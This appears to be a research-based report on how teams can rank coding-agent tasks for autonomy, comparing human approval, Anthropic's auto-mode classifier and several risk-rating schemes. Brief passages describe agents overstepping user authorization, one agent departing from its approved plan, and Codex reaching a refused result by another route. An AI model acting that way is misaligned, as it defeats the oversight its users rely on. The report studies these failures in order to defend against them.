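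The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Claude Code's auto mode, in which an AI classifier reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' blocking rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

Adding human approval to the classifier would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to only 89.6%, because people blocked just six of the 116 commands the classifier missed. People blocked about 15% of the commands the classifier caught, so the two checks tended to miss the same commands, as two models reviewing the same code often do.

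Fatigue explains only part of the result, since even fresh testers missed about five dangerous commands in six.

There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% to every engineer. Anthropic was studying its own product and published the result when it made auto mode the default on most of its plans. The testers weren't working on their own code, and a bad command in a test environment wouldn't have harmed them. Someone looking at a command for their own company's database would presumably read it more carefully. But 13.6% is so far below 89% that engineers who approve commands routinely would probably still do worse than the classifier, even if they did several times better than the testers.

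Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session had done and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work. And because every session had been flagged, neither figure is a failure rate for ordinary use.

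### What the classifier checks

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that most actions never reach the classifier. Reading a file needs no check because it can't change anything, and edits inside the project folder need none because version control can undo them. Shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere go to the classifier, which first runs a quick check that errs toward blocking. If that check flags an action, the model examines the same material again and reasons through it before deciding.

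The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision, and hostile text on a web page doesn't reach it. When the classifier blocks a command, the agent has to look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

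Before the 1,053-tester study, Anthropic tested the system on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorized. It missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history.

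The quick check alone missed 6.6% of the 52 actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the slower check cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. That tradeoff is sensible for everyday coding, where a false alarm on one harmless action in 12 would be frustrating. For changes to production, a team might prefer to use the quick check alone and have a person review whatever it blocks.

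*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the classifier independently, but on deliberately ambiguous tasks, where even a careful person might not know what the user had authorized.

Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. That advice makes sense only if they review far more carefully than the testers did.

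### Why people approve without looking

Psychologists described the problem long before coding agents existed. Ghanem recounts Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more reliable an automated system is, the less practice people get at stepping in, and the harder the cases are when they have to. In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the evidence that people stop checking a system that is usually right. This affects experts as well as novices, and training doesn't reliably prevent it. People become more vigilant when the system's reliability varies.

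Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. This doesn't prove they are careless, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. How often users avoid the prompts is better evidence of carelessness. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

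Many developers who review an agent's code carefully still approve some of its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A team therefore shouldn't assume that its best code reviewers will also be good at approving commands.

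Developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were also more likely to report approving actions without close review. Of this group, 70% often did so for some type of action, compared with 43% of those who hadn't heard of one. Heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but the association remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These self-reports don't show that awareness makes people careless, but they suggest that circulating the PocketOS story won't be enough to make staff read approval prompts.

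Some approval prompts are also nearly impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions to run automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effects. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

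People seem to do better when they can understand the request. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of errands. Those who had to approve all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the ones that went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Their job was shorter and easier than the coding testers', so the two rates aren't directly comparable. But Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, which probably helped.

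Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, recommend that an approval prompt also show users whether the action can be undone, and how. In their survey, 76.6% of practitioners said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Such a request is much easier to recognize from the words "permanently deletes the production database and its backups" than from a long command containing an unfamiliar identifier.

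### A few actions carry most of the risk

A person who has to approve every action spends most of their time on low-stakes ones, since Anthropic estimates that only about 0.8% of agents' tool calls are irreversible. The estimate comes from the company's February 2026 usage study, in which Claude assessed a sample of tool calls from customers' agents for risk, autonomy, reversibility and human involvement. The researchers also analyzed whole Claude Code sessions, because they couldn't link the customers' calls into complete tasks.

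The estimate covers only one company's traffic and may include tests with no real consequences. It also weights every call equally, so an agent that edits files hundreds of times affects it much more than one that sends a single payment.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which eight are irreversible, and gets 1% of each kind wrong. A reversible mistake takes five minutes to fix, while an irreversible one costs 100 hours of work. The expected loss is then:

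- reversible actions: 992 × 0.01 × 5 minutes = about 50 minutes
- irreversible actions: 8 × 0.01 × 6,000 minutes = 480 minutes

The eight irreversible actions account for about 91% of the expected loss. If a person spends ten seconds on each of the 1,000 prompts, the job takes nearly three hours, and each irreversible action gets only ten seconds of review. Spending the same total time on those eight alone would allow about 21 minutes for each.

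This works only if software can pick out the eight. A list based on reversibility alone would miss some dangerous actions, such as the firewall change that blocked emergency calls.

Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one. In the February study, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let every action through automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches in which the agent works on its own), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to monitoring the work and intervening when necessary. It advises against rules that require a person to approve every action.

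The interruptions show that these users are paying attention, but not that they catch dangerous commands. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Interrupting works well on an agent that spends 20 minutes rewriting the wrong module, but it would not have stopped the PocketOS deletion, which was a single request.

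### Approving plans and rules

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Part of the gap must come from ordinary disagreement, since users may reject a safe plan because it isn't what they wanted. But the gap also suggests that people read plans, and it is easier to notice in a plan that the agent has misunderstood the job. For example, "Delete all accounts unused for 12 months" is easier to question than the 40th database command that carries it out.

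An approved plan protects the system only if the agent follows it, and Grigorev's agent did not. Terraform can save a list of planned changes and later apply exactly that list, but it will not run if its state file has changed since the list was saved. If a person approves the saved list and the agent's credential allows nothing else, the agent can make only the changes that person approved. Without such a mechanism, the agent should have to stop and ask for approval again before departing from the plan.

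Refusing an action can be as incomplete a safeguard as approving one, because the agent may reach the same result through a different action. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues about turning down several requests from Codex, which eventually stopped asking and carried on another way. If the person wants to prevent data from being deleted by any means, blocking one deletion command isn't enough. The rule has to prohibit deleting the data, and ideally the agent's credentials shouldn't permit it.

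Approving rules in advance also reduces the number of prompts. Ghanem recommends that an accountable person define a set of reversible, limited actions that the agent may take alone, and that people audit a sample of the actions it takes. He predicts that when there are many actions, this would catch more errors than approving each one, but nobody has tested the prediction directly.

Yan's experiment suggests caution about leaving such rules to individual users. Another group of participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. The group blocked only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, a smaller share than the people who reviewed every action individually. When the agent asked about such an action,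 they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the other group. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel already protected. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, which makes the comparison less reliable.

The "never" rules blocked all 31 of the excessive actions they applied to. Rules worked when they settled in advance whether an action was allowed, and an organization can write them once for everybody.

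### What an approval gate is worth in a ranking

Having a person approve each action can lower the chance that a mistake takes effect, but it doesn't change the action's reversibility or blast radius. How much it helps depends on how many mistakes the reviewers catch, which the team has to measure.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose counting an agent as working under human approval only if the logs show real review, with people taking time over requests and sometimes editing or rejecting them. If people approve by reflex, the agent is rated at a higher level of autonomy, whatever its settings. Hsu and colleagues also suggest occasionally inserting a harmless but wrong request and intercepting it if the reviewer approves.

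Planted requests also help with the problem Bainbridge identified, because they give reviewers practice at saying no. A team needs to plant a fair number of them before it can trust the measured catch rate. If a reviewer catches 18 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from 70% to 97%.

The table applies the rates from the 1,053-tester study to 1,000 dangerous commands and adds a limit that doesn't depend on attention.

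| Control | Dangerous commands that would go ahead |
|---|---|
| Approval by a person | 864 |
| Approval by a person after 50 or more prompts | About 950 |
| Automatic classifier | 110 |
| Classifier, then approval by a person | 104 |
| A credential that doesn't permit the command | None, unless the agent finds another credential |

An engineer who knows the system and has 20 minutes for one change should do far better than the result in the first row. But until a team has tested its reviewers, it should rank a task that needs their approval as if the agent worked alone. Requiring a second person's approval doesn't change this if neither person reads the request. Amazon reportedly required a second approval for some AI-assisted changes, but denies having done so.

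The classifier deserves more trust than routine clicking, but it would still let 110 commands through. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's article of the same name, agrees that the classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He would like more independent confirmation, and he doubts that any version could stop an agent from installing a malicious package when the installation looks like a normal part of running the tests. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

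Permissions, spending caps and rate limits work as well on the 500th request as on the first, so a team should set them before it decides what people must approve. People are then left with decisions that a permission can't settle, such as whether to delete the accounts of paying customers who never log in. Wu and colleagues found that 65% of developers want an agent to check with them before it changes critical, production or security-sensitive code. A team can reasonably require this if the agent makes few approval requests and clearly explains what each would do, and if the person who receives them has time to refuse them.

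## How do the criteria combine into a ranking?

A task often rates well on one criterion and badly on another. An engineer can switch a feature flag back within seconds, but the flag may affect every customer. Deleting an old test file is permanent, but it will probably affect nobody. To decide which of these tasks to give an agent first, a team needs a rule for weighing one rating against another, and the published schemes use quite different rules.

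### Schemes that set a ceiling

Microsoft sets the autonomy ceiling by combining reversibility and blast radius:

| | Low blast radius | Medium blast radius | High blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy to reverse** | Execute autonomously | Execute on approval | None given |
| **Hard to reverse** | Execute on approval | Suggest | Suggest |

Microsoft assigns no level to actions with high reversibility and a high blast radius. Many routine changes fall into this gap, such as turning on a flag for all users, editing a DNS record or changing a global setting. Cloudflare's December 2025 outage began with a change of this kind. For highly reversible actions, Microsoft lowers the maximum level by one when the blast radius goes from low to medium, so "suggest" would be the natural level for a high one. A team can also release the change gradually, which reduces the blast radius to one that Microsoft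 covers.

Microsoft's *Exercise* applies the scheme to ten tasks of an imaginary team at a financial company. The agent may do four alone: assigning bug reports, summarizing pipeline failures, describing pull requests and writing a weekly report. Some of the other answers depend on criteria that the table leaves out. A template for new storage accounts needs approval because someone has to compare it with the company's standards, so that answer depends on verifiability. Policy exemptions stay at "inform" because a person has to authorize them, however confident the team is in the agent.

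The ceilings don't limit this team much, because the four autonomous tasks come up daily or weekly, while the four that touch production security, credentials or policy come up monthly, quarterly or as needed.

Ghanem uses five criteria. Reversibility and verifiability are two of them. Consequence is how severe the harm would be, time-criticality is whether the decision has to come sooner than a competent person could review it, and adversarial exposure is whether an attacker can influence what the agent reads. His rule, slightly simplified, is:

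| Highest level | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | Fast automatic undo, low consequence, a strong independent check and low exposure to attackers | Removing duplicate alerts |
| Autonomy within limits set in advance | All but one of those conditions hold, or there is no time for review and the action is easy to undo or check | Blocking a network address for a limited time |
| Approval of each action | High consequence or a poor undo, with enough time for review | Merging code that handles sign-in |
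| Advice only | A weak check, combined with high consequence or exposure to attackers | Interpreting odd behavior in an industrial control system |

Some decisions always stay with people, including changes to the specification, to the agent's limits or to the models themselves.

An action can meet more than one of these sets of conditions. Suppose an agent can disconnect a hospital pharmacy's computer that may be under attack. Someone can easily reconnect it and there is no time for review, which would allow the agent to act within limits. But no independent check can confirm the attack, and a wrong decision delays patients' medicine, which would limit the agent to advising. Choosing the lower level is more cautious, but then nobody may act in time. The hospital would have to settle such cases in advance.

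The two schemes also differ on production deployments. Microsoft requires human authorization for every deployment that an agent starts. Ghanem would let an agent deploy its own patch without approval if the patch has passed reliable automatic tests and goes first to a canary with automatic rollback. Ghanem's rule seems better for teams that really have those protections, because a working canary is a better safeguard than a tired approver, but Microsoft's is the safer default for teams that haven't built them.

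### PagerDuty's grid and the measure of benefit

A ceiling determines how much an agent may do, but not which permitted tasks are worth automating. PagerDuty's *Before AI Ships Code, Show Me the Receipts* (2026) addresses both questions. The company, whose software alerts engineers to outages, analyzed a few thousand of its own pull requests and sorted them into ten categories of work. Documentation, configuration changes and dependency updates are at the low-risk end, with new features and schema migrations at the high-risk end.

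Each change also gets an impact tier from one to five, based on its reach and how easily someone could reverse it. A tier-one change might affect several services. Tier five includes mechanical edits to a single file. The categories and tiers together make 50 groups, so PagerDuty can check an agent's record on similar changes before deciding which ones could skip review.

The tiers matter most for configuration. PagerDuty puts configuration changes among the safer categories, but they triggered a large share of Google's outages. A team that used only the categories would probably automate some dangerous edits early. However, the tiers combine reach and reversibility in one number, so a flag that affects everyone for a minute and a deletion that permanently affects one customer could end up in the same tier, although they need different protections.

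PagerDuty measures the benefit of automating a group of tasks as effort multiplied by frequency, so a ten-minute job that comes up every working day is worth about 40 hours a year, while an hour's work that comes up once a year is worth one. It estimates effort from when developers saved their changes, which leaves out research and discussion. By this measure, more than half of its pull requests took less than an hour, and about 97% took less than a working day.

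Effort should mean the time a person saves after checking the agent's work, not the time the task used to take.

Some repetitive work isn't worth doing. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with cybersecurity agencies from four other countries, advises organizations to consider reducing or eliminating low-value processes, since this may be less risky than using an agent. For example, a team should stop producing a weekly report that nobody reads.

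PagerDuty's system classifies real work and collects evidence, but it doesn't yet decide what to merge. Anything without an explicit policy still goes to a person.

### What official guidance and DeepMind add

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's regulator for information technology and media, groups the factors by whether they affect the severity or the likelihood of a failure. Severity depends on how much error the field tolerates, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, whether it can write as well as read, and whether its actions are reversible. Likelihood depends on the complexity of the task and the system, the agent's exposure to untrusted outside content, who supplies the agent, and how much it decides for itself.

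The rating determines how much autonomy an agent gets, but autonomy also adds risk. A team that rated a task while the agent followed a fixed procedure should therefore rate it again before letting the agent choose its own steps.

IMDA describes how one company combined the factors but doesn't prescribe a method. Dayos, which sells business automation, scored each type of internal IT request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests went into a tier that the agent handles without an engineer, 30% into one where an engineer approves the fix, and 10% into one that the agent doesn't work on.

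Dayos classes password resets and access requests as fully reversible. That seems too generous, because an impostor who gets a new password may read private data before the company locks the account.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists 11 task characteristics, including criticality, uncertainty, verifiability and reversibility. It treats delegation as a problem with competing goals and looks for options that are "Pareto optimal", meaning no available alternative is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one.

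Comparing tasks on each criterion settles the easy cases without weights. A documentation fix is safer than dropping a database column on practically every criterion, so it comes first. But this method doesn't rank the flag against the old test file, because the flag is easier to undo and the file affects fewer people. To rank those two, someone has to decide how much extra reach to accept in exchange for an easier undo.

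Tomašev and colleagues also propose a "complexity floor", below which short, predictable, unimportant tasks skip the procedure because it would take more effort than they justify. Similarly, an hour-long meeting to rate a task isn't worthwhile if delegating the task would save only ten minutes a year.

### Why multiplying ratings misleads

Many teams will want to score each task from one to ten on every criterion and multiply the scores. Manufacturers did this for decades in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method for deciding which possible faults to deal with first. They multiplied each fault's ratings for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection to get its "risk priority number".

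When the ratings are multiplied together, a fault rated 10, 2 and 2 scores 40, while one rated 4, 4 and 4 scores 64. If the first is the loss of a customer database and the second is a batch of wrongly labelled tickets, the team would deal with the labels first.

Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, explains the error. Such ratings are ordinal, which means they give an order but no distances. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad, so the product has no meaning. Invented quantities for the two faults show how far off it can be:

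- **Ratings 10, 2 and 2:** $10 million × 1 in 10,000 × a 10% chance of missing it = $100 per run
- **Ratings 4, 4 and 4:** $1,000 × 1 in 100 × a 30% chance of missing it = $3 per run

The fault with the lower score costs about 33 times as much.

Very different faults can also get the same score. Wheeler points out that the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 different products. In an example from the trade magazine Quality Digest, a fault that can kill a customer (10, 8 and 3) and one that causes minor annoyance (3, 8 and 10) both score 240.

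The car industry has replaced the risk priority number with tables of "action priority", according to AIAG's *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis*. The tables come from a handbook that this American industry group wrote with its German counterpart, and they give the most weight to severity, then to frequency, then to detection.

Putting severity first can mislead too. Wheeler suggests writing the three ratings side by side as a code and sorting by that, so the other ratings matter only when severity is tied. A reader objected that 811 would then rank above 799, even though the first fault is only slightly more severe, very rare and easy to detect, while the second happens constantly and usually goes undetected. Another reader suggested estimating the actual cost and probabilities, which can be multiplied. That is harder than picking numbers from one to ten, but it solves both problems.

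### Expected loss in real units

For an agent's action, the calculation is:

expected loss per run = chance of error × chance that checks miss it × (temporary harm + permanent loss)

Temporary harm depends on how many users the error reaches and for how long. Permanent loss is the harm that remains after the best available undo. Estimates of the chance that checks miss an error should be based on the agent's own errors where possible, rather than planted ones.

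The figures below are invented for a company that changes feature flags often and deletes old storage once a month.

| | Feature-flag change | Storage deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error | 2% | 0.2% |
| Chance that checks miss it | 50% | 50% |
| Temporary harm | $400 | $20,000 |
| Permanent loss | $0 | $380,000 |
| Expected loss per run | $4 | $400 |

The agent makes a tenth as many errors when it deletes storage, but each of those errors does 100 times as much damage on average. A team that ranked tasks by the agent's success rate would therefore put them in the wrong order.

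Suppose each run saves an engineer 15 minutes, worth $25. The flag change then gains the company $21 per run, and the deletion loses $375. Frequency doesn't change which task is worth delegating, because it multiplies the gain and the loss equally. At 50 flag changes a month, the company gains $1,050, while more frequent deletions would lose more money. Frequency is useful for choosing among tasks that are already worth delegating.

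The company can also use the formula to decide which improvement is worth making. If it keeps deleted storage for 60 days, the permanent loss disappears in nearly all cases and the temporary harm might fall to $2,000. The expected loss would then drop from $400 to $2 with the same agent and error rate.

The chance of error is the weakest part of the expected-loss estimate. Without delayed deletion, the company would break even only if the agent deleted the wrong storage less than once in 8,000 runs. To be 95% confident of such a rate, the company would need to see about 24,000 deletions without a mistake, which would take 2,000 years at one a month. It could test the agent on copies, but these might lack whatever confuses the agent in production. The expected loss from rare and very costly errors may therefore be little more than a guess, even if the figure looks exact.

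Expected loss is an average, so it also leaves out how bad the worst case is. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $4 million has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $4, but losing $4 million would bankrupt a small company.

### Ceilings that no benefit can outweigh

A ceiling avoids both problems. If the policy says that a person must carry out every permanent deletion of customer data, nobody has to estimate the agent's error rate, and no amount of saved time can justify an exception. The joint guidance from the five countries similarly favors "resilience, reversibility, and risk containment over efficiency gains", as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

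The objection is that ceilings give up value even when every risk is small. For example, an agent might delete expired preview sites, which developers use to look at a change before release. The deletion is permanent, so Microsoft's table requires approval. If 1% of deletions are wrong, nothing catches them, and a developer spends $20 worth of time rebuilding each site, the expected loss is 20 cents per deletion. Two minutes of an engineer's time to approve a deletion costs $3.33. At 200 deletions a week, the company would spend $667 on approvals to prevent at most $40 of damage.

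Companies have run into this with code freezes, which are a kind of ceiling on everyone. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports that freezes at Amazon Prime Video blocked all changes regardless of risk and created a lot of extra work for developers. The paper presents a model that picks out the risky changes instead, and it found 83% of them. Code complexity was a much better signal than the number of changed lines, which was noisy. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes using LLM-Based Prediction Models* (2026) reports that another large, unnamed technology company has moved away from freezes during busy sales periods because they reduced productivity.

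But a risk score that misses 17% of risky changes shouldn't be the only protection either. Meta combines the two methods. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) tested models there that predict whether a code change will cause a severe outage. With their baseline model, holding back the riskiest 5% of changes caught 18.7% of the outages, and holding back the riskiest half caught 84.6%, so the "safe" half still contained about 15% of them.

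*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company now uses a later version of the score. Meta's RADAR system lets some changes into the main codebase without human review. A change made by an AI tool working from approved instructions for one type of change can qualify if it is among the safest 50%. Changes by other AI tools have to be in the safest 20%. For changes by people, the usual limit is the safest 5%.

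A change needs more than a good score. RADAR excludes open-source code, code covered by financial reporting law and anything that needs additional review. A language model then reads most of the changes, and a single sign of risk, such as a logic error or an exposed password, sends a change to a person. Each set of instructions for Meta's main AI editing tool must also go 60 days without causing an incident, and has a daily limit.

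RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes. People reverted them a third as often as other changes, and they caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. Since RADAR selects safe changes, they should cause fewer incidents with or without human review. The low rates show that the filters select well, but they don't show that human reviewers added nothing.

Bhati gives a similar formula. The team excludes plans that break mandatory rules on security, policy or reliability, then chooses the plan with the greatest expected value after subtracting its cost, the expected loss from failures and the human attention it uses, each with a weight the organization sets. This is the right structure if the mandatory rules cover losses the company couldn't accept or error rates it can't measure. The preview sites involve neither, so their rank should depend on expected loss.

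### A backlog of eight tasks

Imagine a company that sells concert tickets and wants to rank eight tasks for its agent. The limits of each task need to be clear before anyone rates it:

- **Documentation fix:** corrects broken links and wrong commands in the user manual
- **Unit tests:** adds new tests but can't edit existing ones
- **Minor dependency update:** installs small new versions of outside code libraries
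- **Alert triage:** groups and labels alerts, while the engineer on duty still sees all of them
- **Flag change:** turns a feature on or off for every customer at once
- **Service restart:** restarts all copies of one service that keeps no data in memory
- **Column-dropping migration:** removes a database column that seems unused
- **Access-role change:** gives a person or program new rights in production

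To rank the tasks, the team first looks up each task's ceiling in Microsoft's table, using "suggest" for the combination the table omits. It lowers the ceiling by one level if observability or verifiability is low, but never below "suggest", because a proposal changes nothing until a person acts on it. It then sorts the tasks by ceiling, and tasks with the same ceiling by hours saved per month. All the ratings and times are invented.

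| Place | Task | Reversibility | Blast radius | Observability | Verifiability | Ceiling | Time saved per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alert triage | High | Low | Medium | Medium | Execute autonomously | 600 × 5 min = 50 h |
| 2 | Unit tests | High | Low | Medium | Medium | Execute autonomously | 40 × 30 min = 20 h |
| 3 | Documentation fix | High | Low | Medium | High | Execute autonomously | 24 × 15 min = 6 h |
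| 4 | Minor dependency update | High | Medium | High | High | Execute on approval | 60 × 25 min = 25 h |
| 5 | Service restart | High | Medium | High | Medium | Execute on approval | 12 × 5 min = 1 h |
| 6 | Flag change | High | High | High | Medium | Suggest | 60 × 4 min = 4 h |
| 7 | Column-dropping migration | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Suggest | 3 × 60 min = 3 h |
| 8 | Access-role change | Low | High | Low | Medium | Suggest | 12 × 5 min = 1 h |

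Dropping the column rates only medium on observability because, although most programs that still use it would fail at once, a monthly report might not fail for weeks. An administrator can withdraw a role in seconds, but whoever had it may already have copied customer data. Excessive rights also cause no errors, so they may go unnoticed.

Dependency updates save more time than either unit tests or documentation but rank below both, because the ranking is based on how soon a task can run without a person. The agent can still prepare dependency updates for approval in the same week.

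A single different rating would move most of the tasks, even if the time saved stayed the same:

| Task | Rating that would change the order | What would cause it | New place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert triage | Observability falls to low | The agent may also silence alerts | 3 |
| Unit tests | Blast radius rises to medium | The agent may edit existing tests, which protect other people's code | 4 |
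| Documentation fix | Verifiability falls to low | Nobody agrees which version of a procedure is right | 4 |
| Minor dependency update | Blast radius falls to low | Only one internal tool uses the library | 2 |
| Service restart | Blast radius falls to low | The agent restarts one copy at a time, after a check for spare capacity | 4 |
| Flag change | Blast radius falls to medium | The flag reaches customers in stages | 5 |
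| Column-dropping migration | Reversibility rises to high | The company hides the column for three months before deleting it | 5 |
| Access-role change | No single rating | Better reversibility alone still leaves a high blast radius | 8 |

Meta's RADAR makes a similar distinction for tests. It treats added tests as a sign of a safe change, but it excludes sets of AI instructions whose names contain words such as "test", so that agents don't alter the test infrastructure without human oversight.

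Blast radius determines how four tasks rank, and the company can change each task's blast radius through permissions or the way it releases changes. Releasing flags in stages would probably improve the flag task's rank more than waiting for a better model.

The four ratings leave out two of Ghanem's criteria that matter here. An attacker may publish a malicious version of a library that could steal passwords from the machine that installs it. If that machine holds production passwords, a dependency update has low reversibility, its ceiling drops to "suggest" and it falls to fifth place. The company could prevent this by installing updates on a machine with no secrets.

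Time-criticality could move the service restart up the ranking. A restart by the agent saves an engineer five minutes, but if customers can't buy tickets until someone answers an alert at 3 a.m., it might save them half an hour. Multiplying effort by frequency leaves out customers' time, so it undervalues rare but urgent work. The company could count the avoided delay as part of the benefit, and let the agent restart one copy of the service at a time without approval.

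Two engineers could rate the same backlog separately and compare their answers. If they differ on whether a documentation fix has medium or high observability, the difference doesn't matter, because the fix has the same ceiling either way. If they disagree about how many customers a flag reaches, they should find out the number before the agent changes the flag.

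## Which tasks come out first, and how have they fared?

The example backlog put alert triage, unit tests and documentation first, but most people who use coding agents give them other work. According to *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), new features made up 43% of the 33,549 pull requests that five agents opened in popular projects up to August 2025. Bug fixes made up 24% and documentation 12%. These pull requests come from AIDev, a public dataset that also records which ones maintainers merged, so the merge rates give a first test of the ranking.

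### Acceptance by kind of task

*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 7,156 closed pull requests from AIDev that someone other than the author had commented on. Microsoft has published newer figures for the .NET runtime, which runs programs written for its .NET platform. Its engineers assigned 878 of the runtime's pull requests to GitHub's Copilot coding agent between May 2025 and March 2026.

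| Kind of work | Merged, AIDev | Merged, .NET runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Routine maintenance (AIDev) or removing old code (.NET) | 84.0% | 84.7% |
| Documentation | 82.1% | 68.1% |
| Refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) | 71.2% | 69.7% |
| New features | 66.1% | 64.5% |
| Bug fixes | 66.0% | 69.4% |
| Tests | 61.5% | 75.6% |
| Performance improvements | 55.4% | 54.5% |

Maintenance comes first and performance last in both columns. The pattern also holds without Pinna's filter. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), which covers all 33,596 agent pull requests in the same part of AIDev, reports 84% for documentation and 55% for performance.

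The choice of agent can matter more than the kind of task. Maintainers merged 83.0% of the bug fixes from OpenAI's Codex but 45.6% of those from Devin, an agent that works largely unattended. That 37-point gap is wider than the 29-point gap between maintenance and performance tasks.

The AIDev figures describe agents from mid-2025, so the ranking of tasks is more useful than the percentages. In the .NET runtime repository, the share of agents' pull requests that were merged rose from 41.7% in the first month to about 71% in early 2026.

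### What a merge rate measures

Agents' pull requests can be rejected for reasons other than a failure by the agent. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 rejected ones and found clear failures, such as broken tests, in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% were rejected for process reasons, such as someone else having already fixed the problem, and 33.1% had no visible reason. If the 34% of bug fixes that maintainers rejected follow the same split, 12% of all fixes were clear failures, or 23% if every unexplained rejection was also a failure.

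Rejected work is sometimes useful. A Microsoft engineer asked the agent to make .NET reject an odd search pattern. To do so, the agent had to alter existing tests, which showed that earlier developers had allowed the pattern on purpose. The engineer rejected the change but estimated that the agent had saved him several hours of investigation.

A merged pull request from an agent may still depend heavily on human work. On the .NET runtime, developers added their own commits to 52% of the agent's merged pull requests, compared with 10% of those written by people.

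Merge rates also depend on who is deciding. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,262 performance fixes by agents. In repositories that had rarely merged agents' other work, 33% of the fixes were merged, compared with 84% in those that had merged it most often. A company should therefore collect its own merge rates before relying on anyone else's.

### What happens after the merge

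Reverts seem a better measure, since they show a team regretted a change. Microsoft found that developers reverted three of the agent's 535 merged pull requests (0.6%) and 33 of 4,251 others (0.8%). *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) reports far higher rates of 6.1% for Codex, 14.5% for Devin and 11.5% for people.

Much of the difference probably comes from how the two studies counted reverts. Microsoft looked for later pull requests with "revert" in the title that named the original. Kraishan looked for any revert-style commit, within 90 days, to the file that the pull request had changed most. In a busy file, that commit may have reverted somebody else's change. Either method can be used to compare agents with people in the same projects, but comparing Microsoft's rate for agents with Kraishan's rate for people would make agents look almost 20 times as reliable.

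Agents' merged pull requests need follow-up repairs more often than people's. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) checked whether a later pull request fixed a fault that a merged one had introduced. They found such a repair within 30 days for 4.5% of agents' merged pull requests. Within the same repositories, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people. Half of the repairs came in the first week, so that is the most useful time for a team to watch an agent's merged work closely.

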